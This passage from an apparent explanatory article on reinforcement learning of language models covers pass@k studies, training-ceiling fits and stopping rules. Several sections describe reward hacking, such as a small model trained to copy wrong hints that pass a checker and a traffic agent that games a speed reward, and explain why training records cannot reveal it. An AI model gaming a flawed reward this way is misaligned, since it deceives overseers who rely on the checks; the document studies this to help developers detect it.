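A developer who read 100 answers after the fifth round would have a 90% chance of missing this answer. After the tenth round it would be the usual one, even though the algorithm and the reward had not changed.

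Real training is less extreme than this. With four samples per prompt, the model would almost never produce the worthless answer in the first round, so that answer would become more likely only if it shared features with more common answers that also scored well.

### Does training leave the base policy's range?

A language model gives every string some probability, so no training method can make it produce an answer that the base policy could never give. Training might still produce answers that nobody would find in practice by sampling the base policy. Researchers have tested for this on tasks with checkable answers, using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

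In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% with 128 samples per problem. On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve almost every problem that its trained version could.

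A large k gives a model more chances to guess the right number, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For most of these problems, both the base model and the trained model produced at least one sound solution.

The same paper contains an unusually clean comparison of six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, all used to train models on the same 2,000 mathematics problems without a KL penalty. The gap between each trained model's single-sample accuracy and the base model's pass@256 ranged only from 42.6 percentage points for RLOO to 43.9 for GRPO. In the same setup, continued training raised single-sample accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. Training for longer seems to have changed the policy much more than switching algorithms did, although the two results come from different sets of problems.

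Later papers disagree about how far the base model limits the trained one. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that, at the sample counts they tested, more questions lost their correct answers after training than gained one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model already contains.

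*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more stopped being solvable. When the team trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training with a suitable curriculum can go beyond the base model.

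Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, measured pass@k for k up to 1,024 on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. GRPO usually raised single-sample accuracy and lowered pass@1,024, especially in mathematics. But on a planning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised single-sample accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%.

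They also sorted the Qwen model's answers by solution method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question had used. In one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a binary search.

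Sixteen samples are too few to show that a method is new, because a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in them. Cheng and colleagues prove that shifting probability among existing methods can raise or lower pass@k without adding any new ones.

The same reasoning should apply to exploits of a flawed reward. A developer who samples a base policy a thousand times will probably see most of the exploits that training would reinforce first. But not seeing an exploit is weak evidence of safety, because Zhao and colleagues' programming model never used the grader's loophole until training without a KL penalty made it common.

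### Raising the ceiling or climbing faster

Algorithms that solve similar problems may differ in how much reward they eventually reach. Khatri and colleagues separated final reward from learning speed by fitting a sigmoid curve to each training run. The curve's ceiling, A, measures the reward the run would eventually reach, and its steepness, B, measures how quickly it would get there. They changed one design choice at a time on an 8-billion-parameter model, then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL.

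| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Generating answers continuously during updates | Little | Much faster |
| Replacing DAPO's loss with GSPO or CISPO | Much higher | – |
| Higher numerical precision in the final layer | Higher (0.52 to 0.61) | – |
| Dividing advantages by the group's spread, the batch's spread or neither | Little | Little |
| Dropping problems the policy already solves 90% of the time | Higher | – |
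| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| 8 to 32 answers per prompt, with the same total batch | Little | Little |

Several changes that raised the ceiling are not algorithmic improvements in the usual sense. Longer answers and larger batches use more compute per step. A larger model also had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the training compute.

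The effects of algorithmic changes also depended on the rest of the recipe. The team reversed one ScaleRL choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in speed. DAPO's loss had a much lower ceiling in the first test, but going back to it here left the ceiling about the same and reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoints of the two curves were equal, reaching 90% of the total gain would take about 16% more compute with DAPO's loss. The ceilings of three identical ScaleRL runs varied by about 0.02, so smaller differences may be due to chance.

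These ceilings measure performance on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, with no separate gold reward, so they do not show whether a better recipe widens the proxy-gold gap. One related result is that, with small batches, performance on the held-out problems kept improving while performance on other benchmarks stalled early. Larger batches raised the ceiling and avoided this early stall, so progress on the training task carried over better to other benchmarks.

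For algorithms that follow such a curve, developers can estimate the ceiling before reaching it. Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run from the first half. Estimates from short runs are less certain. Cheng and colleagues fitted the sigmoid and a logarithmic curve, in which performance keeps rising with compute, to the first 200 steps of two runs. Both curves fitted almost perfectly, but when the runs continued to step 350, one run stayed closer to the logarithmic curve and the other leveled off. Predictions were also less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

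### One algorithm, run for longer

More training with the same algorithm can destroy performance. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had to translate six digits into pairs of digits using a table of rules. The checker tested only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint in which the last pair was right and the earlier digits were wrong, so the model could pass the check by copying this wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the model on examples of correct answers, copied hints and failures.

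Over the 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. From a second starting point, acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8% and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. The model was tiny and the team had taught it the exploit, so these runs show only how fast GRPO can amplify an existing exploit.

Correct answers and copied hints both scored 1, so the reward did not favor the exploit here. The tilted policy raises the probabilities of equally scored answers by the same factor, so it could only have increased correctness, to about 44% if all prompts resembled the average. Correctness instead fell to 2.2% because of the training process.

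One likely cause is that these runs had no KL penalty. In the simplified model that Cheng and colleagues analyze, training without a penalty converges to the rewarded strategy that was most common at the start, whereas even a very small penalty preserves the base policy's proportions among the rewarded strategies. Before GRPO began, copied hints made up 39.1% of all answers, more than correct answers did. If this explanation is right, an algorithm that came closer to the ideal optimum would have done less harm than GRPO.

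In a simulated choice problem in the same paper, the effect of more training depended on what share of accepted answers were wrong at the start. Correctness rose throughout training when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%.

If p is the share of answers accepted and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, correctness is p(1 − q). Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.4. Increasing p by 0.01 adds 0.006 to correctness, while increasing q by 0.01 subtracts 0.008. Training can therefore raise p at every step and still start to lower correctness once q rises fast enough.

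### Greater capability and sudden onset

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* gave early evidence that stronger optimization leads to reward hacking. It tested agents with nine flawed rewards across simulated traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. True reward fell under five of them, and under four of those it fell suddenly once the policy network passed a certain size.

In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway, and its reward was the average speed of traffic instead of the average commute time. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the other vehicles slightly, while larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Stopping the car raised the average speed because highway traffic no longer had to make room, but it made the average commute longer because the car's passengers were stuck.

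Each task used a single algorithm. More capability was not always harmful. In the Atari game, an agent rewarded for surviving while firing few shots usually scored more points as its network grew.

The experiments reveal a weakness in comparing runs at the same proxy reward. Giving the traffic agent finer control left its proxy reward roughly constant but lowered its true reward. More accurate infection data had a similar, smaller effect in the pandemic task. Two policies with the same proxy reward can therefore differ in quality if one has abilities the other lacks. The invented example with the fast and slow algorithms assumes this doesn't happen.

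The sudden falls also make it risky to extrapolate from smaller models or earlier checkpoints. Repeated best-of-4 shows how a similar jump could occur during training, because an exploit that grows by a constant factor each round is hard to notice until shortly before it dominates. The jumps in the traffic and pandemic tasks occurred as network size increased, so they may have a different cause.

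### When developers stop

The argument that better algorithms cause more overoptimization assumes that developers do not stop earlier when the algorithm improves. In the invented example, the choice of stopping rule decides whether the fast algorithm does any harm:

| Stopping rule | Gold reward, slow | Gold reward, fast |
|---|---|---|
| At the peak of gold reward | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| After 100 GPU-hours | 0.9 | 1.5 |
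| After 400 GPU-hours | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| At 8 nats | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| At a proxy reward of 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A team that stops training at the peak gets the same model from either algorithm, but the faster one saves 200 GPU-hours. Keeping a fixed schedule after switching to the faster algorithm is dangerous only if the schedule was already long enough to bring the old algorithm near its peak. A schedule of 100 GPU-hours stops both algorithms before their peaks, so the faster one produces the better model.

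Teams can also save copies of the policy during training and go back to the best one. A faster algorithm then needs more frequent checks. With checks every 150 GPU-hours, the fast algorithm's saved copies would have proxy rewards of 3, 6 and so on, and the best would have a gold reward of 1.9. With checks every 300 GPU-hours, the first copy would already be past the peak, with a gold reward of 1.5. Scheduling checks by the proxy reward gained, instead of by hours or steps, avoids this problem.

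All these rules except the fixed limits on time and divergence need a trustworthy measure of quality, either during the run or beforehand to set the target score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the training record cannot provide this measure when the checker never rejects a correct answer. Even a record of every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient would look the same whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong. In the simulation where correctness rose and then fell, nothing in the record showed when it began to fall.

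Independent labels can show when a policy's accuracy starts to decline, but this can take many labels. Suppose about half of a policy's answers are correct. With 100 labeled answers from each of two checkpoints, the estimated difference in accuracy has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed. With 400 from each, the standard error is 3.5 points.

Each label may help more when it guides the training itself. In the digit task, the team checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the labels to push the policy away from wrong ones. This took an average of 72 labels per run. After 20 rounds, correctness had risen to 95.2%, while ordinary GRPO had reduced it to 2.2%. There was only one exploit and it was very common, so a few labels were enough to identify it. Rarer or more varied exploits would need more labels.

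Published experiments often fix the length of training in advance. The digit task ran for 20 rounds, Cheng and colleagues first trained for 200 steps, and Khatri and colleagues set budgets in GPU-hours. This is convenient for research, but a team that did the same with a flawed reward and a faster algorithm would risk training past the peak. A laboratory could measure that risk by keeping the reward and data fixed and reporting its hacking rate before and after changing the algorithm. It would make this comparison once at the same number of steps and once at the same proxy reward.
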